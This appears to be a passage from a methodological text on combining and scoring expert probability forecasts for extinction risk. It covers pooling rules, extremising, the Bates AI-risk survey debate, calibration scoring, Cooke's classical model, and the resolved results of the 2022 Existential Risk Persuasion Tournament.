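*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes the same rule as averaging the logarithms of the odds ("log-odds") and converting the result back. The three rules give results that differ by a factor of almost ten on the same answers. They also respond very differently when one judge changes an answer.

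| Change | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 1% | 0.74% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to 1 in 100 billion | 7.2% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Middle answer rises from 1% to 3% | 7.6% | 3% | 0.92% |
| Highest answer rises from 30% to 90% | 19.2% | 1% | 1.3% |

The highest answers dominate the arithmetic mean. If one judge in ten says 90%, the mean is at least 9%, whatever the other nine say. The geometric mean is sensitive to extreme answers at both ends, but the lowest usually move it most, because answers about extinction can fall below the rest by a much larger factor than they can rise above them. The median is unaffected by how extreme the outer answers are, but it depends entirely on the judge in the middle.

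If anyone answers exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero too. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* follows a convention that extends this to every pooling rule, setting the pooled figure to 0 if anyone answers 0 and nobody answers 1. On a question about extinction, a single judge could then overrule the rest of the panel. Replacing zeros with a small number avoids this, but the result depends on the number chosen. If the lowest of the five judges had answered zero instead of 0.01%, and the organisers had changed that zero to 1%, the geometric mean would be 1.8%, which is higher than it was with the 0.01% answer.

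### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean is exactly right if one expert has the correct probability and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a person who knows nothing about a subject and hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. If the experts are equally likely to be right, the probability is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

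The geometric mean suits judges who all hold part of the truth. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), it is exact for two judges who repeat the same evidence, or whose answers come from samples of equal size. If all the judges agree on how strongly new evidence counts, the geometric mean gives the same result whether they update their answers before pooling or pool first and then update. The arithmetic mean lacks this property.

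Using the median means assuming that the outer answers may be careless or dishonest, so their exact size carries little information. This protects a panel against a judge who writes 1 in 100 billion to mean "no", but it also discards the answer of a judge who has good evidence for a very low number.

Supporters of the other two rules disagree mainly about whether to trust very low answers. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and someone with inside knowledge gives it 1 in 1,000. If the insider's figure then falls to 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean barely moves from 5%, while the geometric mean falls from 1.0% to 0.3%. The insider's stronger evidence should affect the result. But scientists sometimes report a calculated probability of one in a trillion without allowing for the chance that the calculation is wrong, and averaging the log-odds then gives great influence to the judge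 who has thought least about mistakes.

Results on ordinary questions slightly favour the geometric mean. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, its average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pooled repeated forecasts by an AI system, found no consistent advantage. It also notes that the arithmetic mean's squared error can never exceed the average squared error of the individual forecasts. Neither result settles which mean to use for extinction, because ordinary questions rarely test cases in which the two means differ tenfold. When all the answers lie between 10% and 90%, the means usually differ by less than three percentage points.

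No rule for combining answers can always be right if it uses only the answers. Suppose three players each hold one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and see only their own. The first two each say there is a 50% chance that the third holds the king. Neither would say this if they held the king, so the third player must have it. Every average of the two answers is 50%, but the correct probability is 100%.

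### Extremising

Extremising means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%. The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor γ greater than 1, which is the same as raising the pooled odds to the power γ. With γ = 2, for example, a pooled probability of 70% becomes 84%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why moving a combined forecast away from 50% can help. A judge who believes an event is 98% likely has much more room to err downwards than upwards, so random errors pull the arithmetic mean towards 50%. These errors hardly affect the median or the average of log-odds. The second reason applies to all three rules. Each judge knows only part of the evidence and so sensibly gives a cautious answer, but the panel's combined evidence could justify greater confidence.

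The evidence for extremising on ordinary questions is fairly good. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues found that extremising the geometric mean of about 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions made it more accurate. On the 899 Metaculus questions, a factor of 1.55 reduced the squared error from 0.116 to 0.111, but that factor was chosen after the answers were known, so the result overstates its benefit. A factor of 2.5, tried on a similar set of questions, did slightly better than no extremising by squared error but worse by a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

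The same correction is risky for very small probabilities. Satopää and colleagues could only narrow the best factor to between 1.16 and 3.92. Factors in that range move a pooled figure of 70% to between 73% and 97%, but they move the five judges' 0.74% to anywhere from 0.34% to about 1 in 220 million. Nobody has enough resolved questions about extinction to choose a factor within the range.

Even the direction may be wrong. Pushing away from 50% assumes that the judges would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. Suppose instead that two judges both started from 1 in 1,000, and that separate pieces of evidence led each of them to 1 in 100. Each piece multiplied the odds by about ten, so the two together justify

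(1/99) × (1/99) / (1/999) = 0.102, or a probability of about 9%.

Both means give 1%. Extremising away from 50% with a factor of 2 gives about 1 in 10,000, which is roughly 900 times too low because it counts the starting point twice, once in each judge's answer. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) gives an example with high probabilities, in which two judges start from 80% and each reach 89% on independent evidence. Adding their log-odds gives 98.5%, but the correct answer is 94.1%.

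The remedy is to extremise away from the starting point. If m is the average log-odds and b is the log-odds of the starting probability, the pooled log-odds become

b + γ × (m − b).

Of the Metaculus questions, 36% had resolved "yes". Using that rate as the starting point, with a factor based on the number of forecasters, reduced the squared error further, to 0.106. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) supports this approach in theory. It shows that when the starting point is known, extremising can do substantially better than averaging if each additional judge adds less new information than the one before. When only the forecasts are known, no method can improve much on a plain average.

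There is no agreed starting point for extinction. Extremising by a factor of 1.5 turns the five judges' 0.74% into 0.06% if they started from 50%, but into 6% if they started from 1 in 10,000. Extremising also assumes that the judges are too cautious. *Every pooling rule has its world* notes that overconfident judges need a smaller factor, and that for two judges with independent evidence, the plain geometric mean is already right if each exaggerates the log-odds twofold. A modeller who cannot defend both a starting point and a factor should not extremise the pooled figure.

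### Judges' opinions and possible worlds

Pooling judges' opinions is easy to confuse with averaging over one's own uncertainty. In the latter case, a single person is unsure which of several situations is real but knows, or assumes, the risk in each. The rules of probability require that person to weight each situation's risk by the situation's probability and add the results, as with the slow and rapid scenarios for AI progress.

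Suppose a house is equally likely to have safe wiring, with a 1% chance of fire this year, or faulty wiring, with a 50% chance. The overall chance of fire is the average of the two, 25.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 9%. An insurer who relied on the 9% figure for 1,000 such houses would expect about 90 fires and have to pay for about 255.

The distinction became important in the debate over an essay Bates wrote for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 15%. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* estimates the risk from an out-of-control AI, assuming that someone builds AI with general human-level abilities. Bates adapted Carlsmith's chain of six steps and asked 42 readers of forums interested in AI risk for a probability at each step. Multiplying the typical answers gave an overall risk of 18.7%. When asked for the overall risk directly,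 the respondents typically gave 23.2%.

Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study the apparent absence of alien civilisations. 5,000 times, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, possibly from a different person each time, and multiplied the six answers. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds across all the products was 1.6%, which the essay presents as its best estimate of the risk.

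The products are often low because a high answer at one step cannot make up for a low answer at another. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would not raise the product. Bates concludes that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world, and that people who combine single best guesses miss this.

Critics objected that if the 5,000 products describe possible worlds, the overall risk must be their arithmetic mean, which is about 9.7%. By the essay's own figures, the worlds with a risk of at least 50% have a combined probability of about 5%. They alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so it cannot be 1.6%.

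Supporters of the geometric mean can reply that it has a good record in pooling forecasts, and that the survey consists of forecasts. But the products are not forecasts that anyone made, since each can mix the opinions of six people. If the task is to pool opinions, the natural procedure is to multiply each respondent's own six answers and pool the totals. Doing so changes both means:

| Rule | Answers mixed between respondents | Each respondent's answers kept together |
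|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.7% | 17.3% |

Mixing lowers the result because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. In an extreme case, one judge gives 10% at all six steps, for a total of one in a million, and another gives 99% at each, for a total of 94%. The arithmetic mean of their totals is 47%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average product is 2.6%, because nearly every combination includes at least one 10%. Bates acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to such correlations. The geometric mean was also sensitive to outliers, rising to about 7% in a rerun without the most extreme answers.

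The 1.6% figure is therefore hard to defend on either reading. If the survey is evidence about possible worlds, it calls for an arithmetic mean, whereas a set of opinions should be combined in a way that keeps each person's answers together. The choice matters in practice because the Future Fund had said that a figure as low as 3% would substantially change its priorities.

Bates has a better argument about what to do with the spread. The owner of the house in the example should get an inspection to learn whether to replace the wiring or stop worrying, rather than plan for a 25.5% risk every year. Bates similarly urges funders to find out whether the risk from AI is high or low, since the two cases call for different policies. This advice works if the spread reflects a fact that research could uncover, such as how hard it is to make AI safe. But some respondents may have given low answers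 because they expect companies and governments to act well. In that case, part of the spread concerns decisions that people have yet to make, and safety work could change those decisions.

### When judges share their errors

A large panel is more reliable than a single judge only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If n judges are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

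n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, fifty judges are worth about three. Adding a thousand more would barely help, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3.

Judges' errors on existential risk are probably correlated, because many judges have read the same books and seen one another's figures. Surveying people outside this group helps more than adding members of it. When several judges have copied a number from the same source, the modeller should count that source once and look for independent ones.

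*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined experts' estimates of quantities whose true values later became known, and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed. The accuracy of their best guesses was modestly correlated. Their percentage errors had very fat tails, meaning that a few errors were enormous compared with the rest. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) uses simulations to show that averages of such figures may never stabilize, however many experts take part.

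Probabilities are safer to average in one respect. Nobody can answer more than 100%, so the arithmetic mean must converge as more judges are added, though it may converge on a number that is far too high. If the true risk is one in a million and one judge in a hundred says 50%, the mean will be at least 0.5%, however many judges the organisers recruit in the same proportions.

### When two camps disagree

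Sometimes the judges fall into two camps with different views of the world, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's project with 22 worried and sceptical participants. The camps' typical probabilities for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 25% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of these is about 12.6%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 1.8%, but neither figure describes what anyone in the project thought.

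The camps also disagreed about what evidence would matter. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the questions most likely to change the worried camp's estimates tended to be about whether researchers can make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Those most likely to change the sceptics' estimates were more often about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Answering one camp's questions would often leave the other camp's estimates unchanged. Pooling the estimates hides this disagreement, whereas running the model separately with each camp's estimates shows which result follows from which view.

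Pooling can be just as misleading when experts supply whole probability distributions. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of methods for clinical trials, warns about taking a geometric mean of distributions that hardly overlap. The result can put most of the probability between them, on values that every expert considers unlikely. An arithmetic mean keeps the separate peaks, which is one reason analysts often prefer it.

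Separate runs also avoid the mistake of averaging yearly rates before working out long-run survival. If one camp puts the yearly risk of extinction at a constant 10% and the other at a constant 0.1%, the expected survival times are 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505 years. Averaging the rates first gives 5.05%, which implies an expected survival time of only about 20 years.

A government that must make one decision still has to weigh the camps against each other. Suppose a safety policy is worth its cost only if the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is above 5%. It passes easily on the worried camp's figure and fails on the sceptics'. If w is the probability that the worried camp is right, the policy is worthwhile when

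w × 25% + (1 − w) × 0.1% > 5%,

which means when w is above about 20%. Officials can then debate whether the worried camp has at least a one-in-five chance of being right, which neither 12.6% nor 1.8% would have told them to ask.

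## Testing and improving calibration

Officials weighing the views of people worried about existential risk against those of sceptics would like to know which group has made better forecasts. This requires a formula for grading probabilities and enough questions with known answers to distinguish skill from luck. Tournaments on politics and economics supply plenty of such questions. Nobody can grade a forecast of human extinction, so researchers test the forecaster on other questions or compare the forecast with those of other skilled people.

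### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability after the outcome. The two most common are

Brier score = (f − x)²

logarithmic score = −ln(f) if the event happens, or −ln(1 − f) if it does not

Here f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.01 and a logarithmic score of 0.11. If the event does not happen, the scores are 0.81 and 2.30.

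Both rules are proper, meaning that people can expect their best score when they state what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

which is lowest when f equals p. The plain distance between f and x lacks this property. A forecaster who believes 30% would expect a distance of 0.42 after saying 30%, but only 0.30 after saying 0%. Organisers who graded people by distance would be rewarding them for rounding every small probability down to zero.

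The Brier score measures more than calibration. Over many questions, the average score splits into three parts:

average Brier score = calibration error + b(1 − b) − resolution

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. The middle term depends only on b, the share of all events that happened, so it reflects the questions rather than the forecaster. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.

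Suppose 20 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and gets a Brier score of 0.16. Another forecaster gives 80% to 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5% to the other 80, of which four happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.07. A modeller who wants to know which hazards are worse needs forecasters with good resolution as well as good calibration.

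### Why small probabilities are hard to score

If the true probability of an event is 0.1%, a judge who says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten. Yet the mistake adds only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.00008, to the expected Brier score. It adds more to the expected logarithmic score:

0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.99) = 0.0067

| True probability | Stated probability | Cost in Brier score | Cost in logarithmic score |
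|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.022 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.059 |

In a contest that paid $1,000 for each point of Brier score, the tenfold mistake would cost the judge about 8 cents on average, so the judge would have little reason to spend an hour checking the answer. The logarithmic score gives a stronger incentive and penalizes people much more heavily for calling a real risk negligible. The penalty is infinite if someone answers zero and the event happens.

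Neither scoring rule can make up for a lack of events. Until the first event, a forecaster who always answers zero has a perfect score under both. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent cases without an event, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even 3,000 such cases would not show whether the true rate was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in a million.

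Karger and colleagues suggested in 2022 that forecasters practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where they could also learn to distinguish stable systems from ones that might suddenly run out of control. A simulation can produce thousands of cases in an afternoon. These can be used to test whether a forecaster handles small probabilities sensibly, but the real world may not behave like the simulation.

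### What improves ordinary forecasts

The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, which included 199 questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from a reference class, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

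At the end of the first year, the project took the top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in five teams of 12. The table gives average Brier scores for the second year. The scores follow Brier's original version, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes and so runs from 0 to 2. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
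|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training improved the scores of people working alone by about a tenth, and teamwork had a larger effect. In the four years of the tournament, training improved average scores by between 6% and 12%, even though it took less than an hour. It made people better calibrated and better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. Overconfidence shrank but did not disappear. In the first two years, when forecasters gave a probability of 100% early in a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time.

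The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain. They were talented, worked with other talented people, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The results don't show how much each factor contributed, because the project had no group of equally strong forecasters working alone. They also don't show how much feedback helped, because everyone saw their own scores. Experience alone seems to have helped little, since people who returned for another year did not score significantly better than newcomers.

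Luck can't account for most of the differences between forecasters. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.65 between people's accuracy in one year and the next, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. But identifying skilled forecasters takes a long record. *The forecasting proficiency test* (Telling the Future), written by a participant in the project, puts the requirement at around 100 questions, which took nine months to collect.

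What the tournament can show about extinction is limited, because nearly all its questions closed within a year and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Kokotajlo nevertheless thinks the project taught general habits of good thinking, since people who did well on one kind of political question tended to do well on others. That is plausible, but the habit most clearly linked to accuracy was comparing an event with similar past cases, and people judging extinction risk have no close cases to compare it with.

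Good forecasters can also score worse than others when something unlikely happens. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian or a member of government forces by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such incidents, and lowered their answers as the weeks passed without one. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

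### Cooke's classical model

Organisers with only a few days can test their judges on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the judges do not. The best-known method of turning the results into weights is the classical model that Roger Cooke published in 1991. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the usual procedure:

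1. For each seed question, the expert gives three values: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance.
2. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in them.
3. The organisers compare these shares with the actual ones to get a calibration score from 0 to 1.
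4. They give the expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. They multiply the two scores and make each expert's weight proportional to the product. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

The calibration score comes from a statistical test. With N seed questions, it uses the quantity

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

where s is the share of true answers in a bin, p is the share that should be there, and the sum runs over the four bins. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck.

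Suppose experts answer 20 seed questions. An expert for whom 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers fall in the four bins scores 1. A somewhat overconfident expert with counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3 scores 0.10. An expert with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6, whose ranges miss the truth more than half the time, scores about 1 in 700,000.

Information scores vary much less than calibration scores, so calibration largely determines the weights. The effect appears in a panel of eight experts on terrorism and conflict that Calleo reanalysed.

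| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 1.454 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.015 | 1.303 | 14% |
| 6 | Below 0.001 | 2.867 | 0% |
| The other five | Below 0.001 | 1.182 to 2.172 | 0% |

Expert 6 gave the narrowest ranges but has no influence, because too many of the true answers fell outside them. If expert 1 put some risk at 1% and expert 4 put it at 10%, the panel's answer would be 0.86 × 1% + 0.14 × 10%, or about 2.3%, whatever the other six experts said.

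### Whether the weights beat a plain average

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the weighted average with a plain average in 45 studies, and the weighted average did better in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two weaknesses in this comparison. Cooke and Goossens scored the results by the same product of calibration and information that sets the weights, and they used the same seed questions for both. A fair test would set the weights using some questions and compare accuracy on others.

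Calleo ran such a test on simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions. When half the experts were badly calibrated, weighting everyone by their scores reduced the error on new questions by 17% compared with equal weights. Excluding experts below the cut-off score that worked best on the seed questions, as the classical model recommends, reduced it by only 5%. When most experts were well calibrated, weighting everyone by their scores reduced the error by 16%, while using the cut-off increased it by 1%. The cut-off gave nearly all the weight to one or two people, which lost most of the benefit of averaging. Performance weights therefore seem worth using, but organisers should hesitate before excluding most of a panel. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that the weights helped panels of language models most when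 some members were unreliable.

Ten seed questions, the median number in the published studies, may also be too few to measure an expert's calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Equal weights avoid this problem but give an incompetent expert as much influence as a good one. The classical model's task is easier than the one Bolger and Rowe considered, because it mainly has to identify experts whose ranges repeatedly miss the truth, and ten questions can reveal someone who misses six times.

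Critics add that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. It depends only on how many true answers fall in each bin, so experts can improve their scores by giving ranges they do not believe. For example, an expert whose true answers had all fallen in the two middle bins could bring the counts closer to the ideal by giving absurd ranges for two questions, one too high and one too low.

Seed questions that share a cause can make well-calibrated experts look poorly calibrated. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions were about the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. If terrorism rose everywhere that year, an expert who had not foreseen it would miss most of them for the same reason, but the test would treat those misses as independent. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. In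 simulations with strongly related questions, the usual test failed up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have failed 5%. Calleo's proposed correction raises everyone's score, but the experts in the political violence study were still poorly calibrated after it was applied.

### Seed questions for extinction

The classical model can handle unprecedented events if the quantity being forecast is familiar. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used it to forecast how leaving the European Union would affect the price of each type of food. No country had left the Union in this way before, but the organisers could still test the experts on related questions.

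Nothing similar exists for extinction as a whole, but organisers could test judges on the steps towards it. They could ask judges of pandemic risk to estimate the death tolls of obscure outbreaks or the number of accidents laboratories reported in a given year. They could ask judges of nuclear risk about the details of past alerts, and judges of AI risk to predict the results of evaluations due out next month. They would have to avoid famous cases, because remembering an answer does not show whether a specialist is well calibrated.

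Seed questions can't cover the last step, from a disaster that kills most people to one that kills everyone, because there are no outcomes to ask about. They also usually test whether 90% of the true answers fall inside the ranges an expert gives, and an expert can pass that test without being able to tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

A modeller could therefore use performance weights for the early steps and equal weights for the last one, then check how much the result changes with equal weights throughout. The seed questions for each step should also come from different fields, because ten questions about AI would mostly test whether the judges had guessed the pace of AI progress, as the results of the 2022 tournament illustrate.

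### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Specialists and superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

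Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI systems achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
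| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would give a combined ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists. But all four depended on how fast AI improved, so together they are closer to a single surprising result, with a ratio between two and four. They give some reason to prefer the specialists' view of how soon powerful AI will arrive, but are much weaker evidence about whether it will kill people.

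Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the specialists more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the specialists' was 600,000. A general belief that technology advances quickly would therefore have made forecasts less accurate on these questions, although it would have improved them on the AI questions.

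Individual participants in both groups were less accurate than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both methods. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but not that it beat the trend method.

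A no-change method will always score well on forecasts of catastrophes until one occurs, so its success doesn't justify setting the risk of extinction to zero. But it does suggest that a modeller should ask judges to start from the current trend and explain any departure from it.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest. With 38 questions, many of them on related subjects, a modest correlation could easily have gone unnoticed. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the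 specialists 9%.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Some much older forecasts have already resolved. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged the chance that national borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of success.

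Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 on the scale from 0 to 1. They also beat a formula that was given the actual frequency of such changes in advance. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, while the others were wrong 45% of the time. Specialists in borders were no more accurate than the others, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. As the forecast period lengthened, accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast for borders as for proliferation.

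Some forecasters did better than a base rate over 25 years, which is encouraging, particularly as they spent only about a minute on each country. But the panels were tiny, with four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. The events were also too common to test the very small probabilities that matter for extinction. Over 25 years, 12% of the countries on the nuclear list declared themselves nuclear powers, and 23% of the borders changed. The researchers had forecasters answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything below 5% down to zero. About 65% of answers were zero, so the study can't show whether anyone could tell 1% from 0.01%.

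The 1997 group also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Converting the group's average estimates to constant yearly rates shows how its members accounted for time.

| Years from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Rate per year | Other forecasters | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
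| 100 | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The specialists' averages are close to a constant risk of about 0.5% a year. The other forecasters' averages imply a yearly risk that starts high and then falls by more than half. These forecasters may have expected the danger to pass, but Tetlock and colleagues found a more general tendency to start with a probability for the first few years and raise it too little for longer periods. Organisers can catch this by showing judges the yearly rates their answers imply.

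The specialists' lower figures earned them better scores because no nuclear war occurred in the first 25 years. If one had broken out by 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a sudden catastrophe will always discredit the top forecasters if they had been less worried than everyone else. They recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions because it penalizes forecasters more heavily for dismissing a real danger. In this example, the logarithmic scores would have been 3.21 for the specialists and 2.63 for the others. The choice of scoring rule does not determine who is right about the next 75 years, but the two groups almost agreed on that question.

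### Scoring forecasts without outcomes

For questions that will not resolve in time, the main substitute is the tournament's reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting another skilled group's median answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could settle on any of several answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write 0 without any thought, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they settle on one of these, none of them gains by changing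 alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, their best choice is to do it too.

In the experiment that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, people answered ten questions about things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. Paying them to predict superforecasters' answers (the reciprocal method) cut the typical error by 0.18 standard deviations compared with offering no reward for accuracy, and paying them according to the real outcomes cut it by 0.19. The reciprocal method did slightly worse when the researchers scored whole ranges of answers instead of best guesses (p = 0.03).

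This is good evidence that the method makes people try. But the superforecasters whose answers served as the target were competing to predict outcomes that would be known within weeks. A target group asked about extinction by 2100 would have no such outcome to predict, so the experiment does not test the method where organisers most need it.

Karger and colleagues then tried reciprocal scoring on questions without a clear resolution. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate, would save from COVID-19. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies for that year correlated at 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, including the low ranks of contact tracing and a ban on large gatherings. It gave less support to the single policy the forecasters ranked highest, a three-week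 stay-at-home order.

They also had to forecast total deaths without any new policy, and these forecasts can be roughly checked against actual deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was 110,000, but about 317,000 had died by the end of September. Some of the gap may reflect events that nobody could have foreseen, such as new variants of the virus. Even so, two teams can agree closely on one set of answers while sharing expectations about the future that are badly wrong.

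The main objection to rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers is that the method can reward shared errors. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that each forecaster receives an independent and unbiased clue about the truth, in which case predicting the others and predicting the truth lead to the same answer. If everyone's clues are biased in the same direction, forecasters who share the error will match one another and win the prize. Shared bias is likely in forecasts of extinction, because many judges rely on the same sources.

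The method can also discourage people from using what only they know. Suppose an AI specialist believes the risk of extinction is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 0.5%. The specialist earns the most by answering 0.5%. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams share information quickly. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a given fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This argument applies to a fact in an obscure article, but not to a judgement that the others have heard and rejected. After the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only about 15%.

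In their 2022 proposals for existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that such scores are only a "silver standard" and that organisers should trust them only where they can be checked against logic or real outcomes. They suggest asking forecasters each time for both their own probability and a prediction of the other group's median. The specialist in the example could then give 10% as their own probability and 0.5% as the predicted median. The organisers could pay for the prediction at once, and the modeller could use the specialist's own probability.

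## Using AI models as judges

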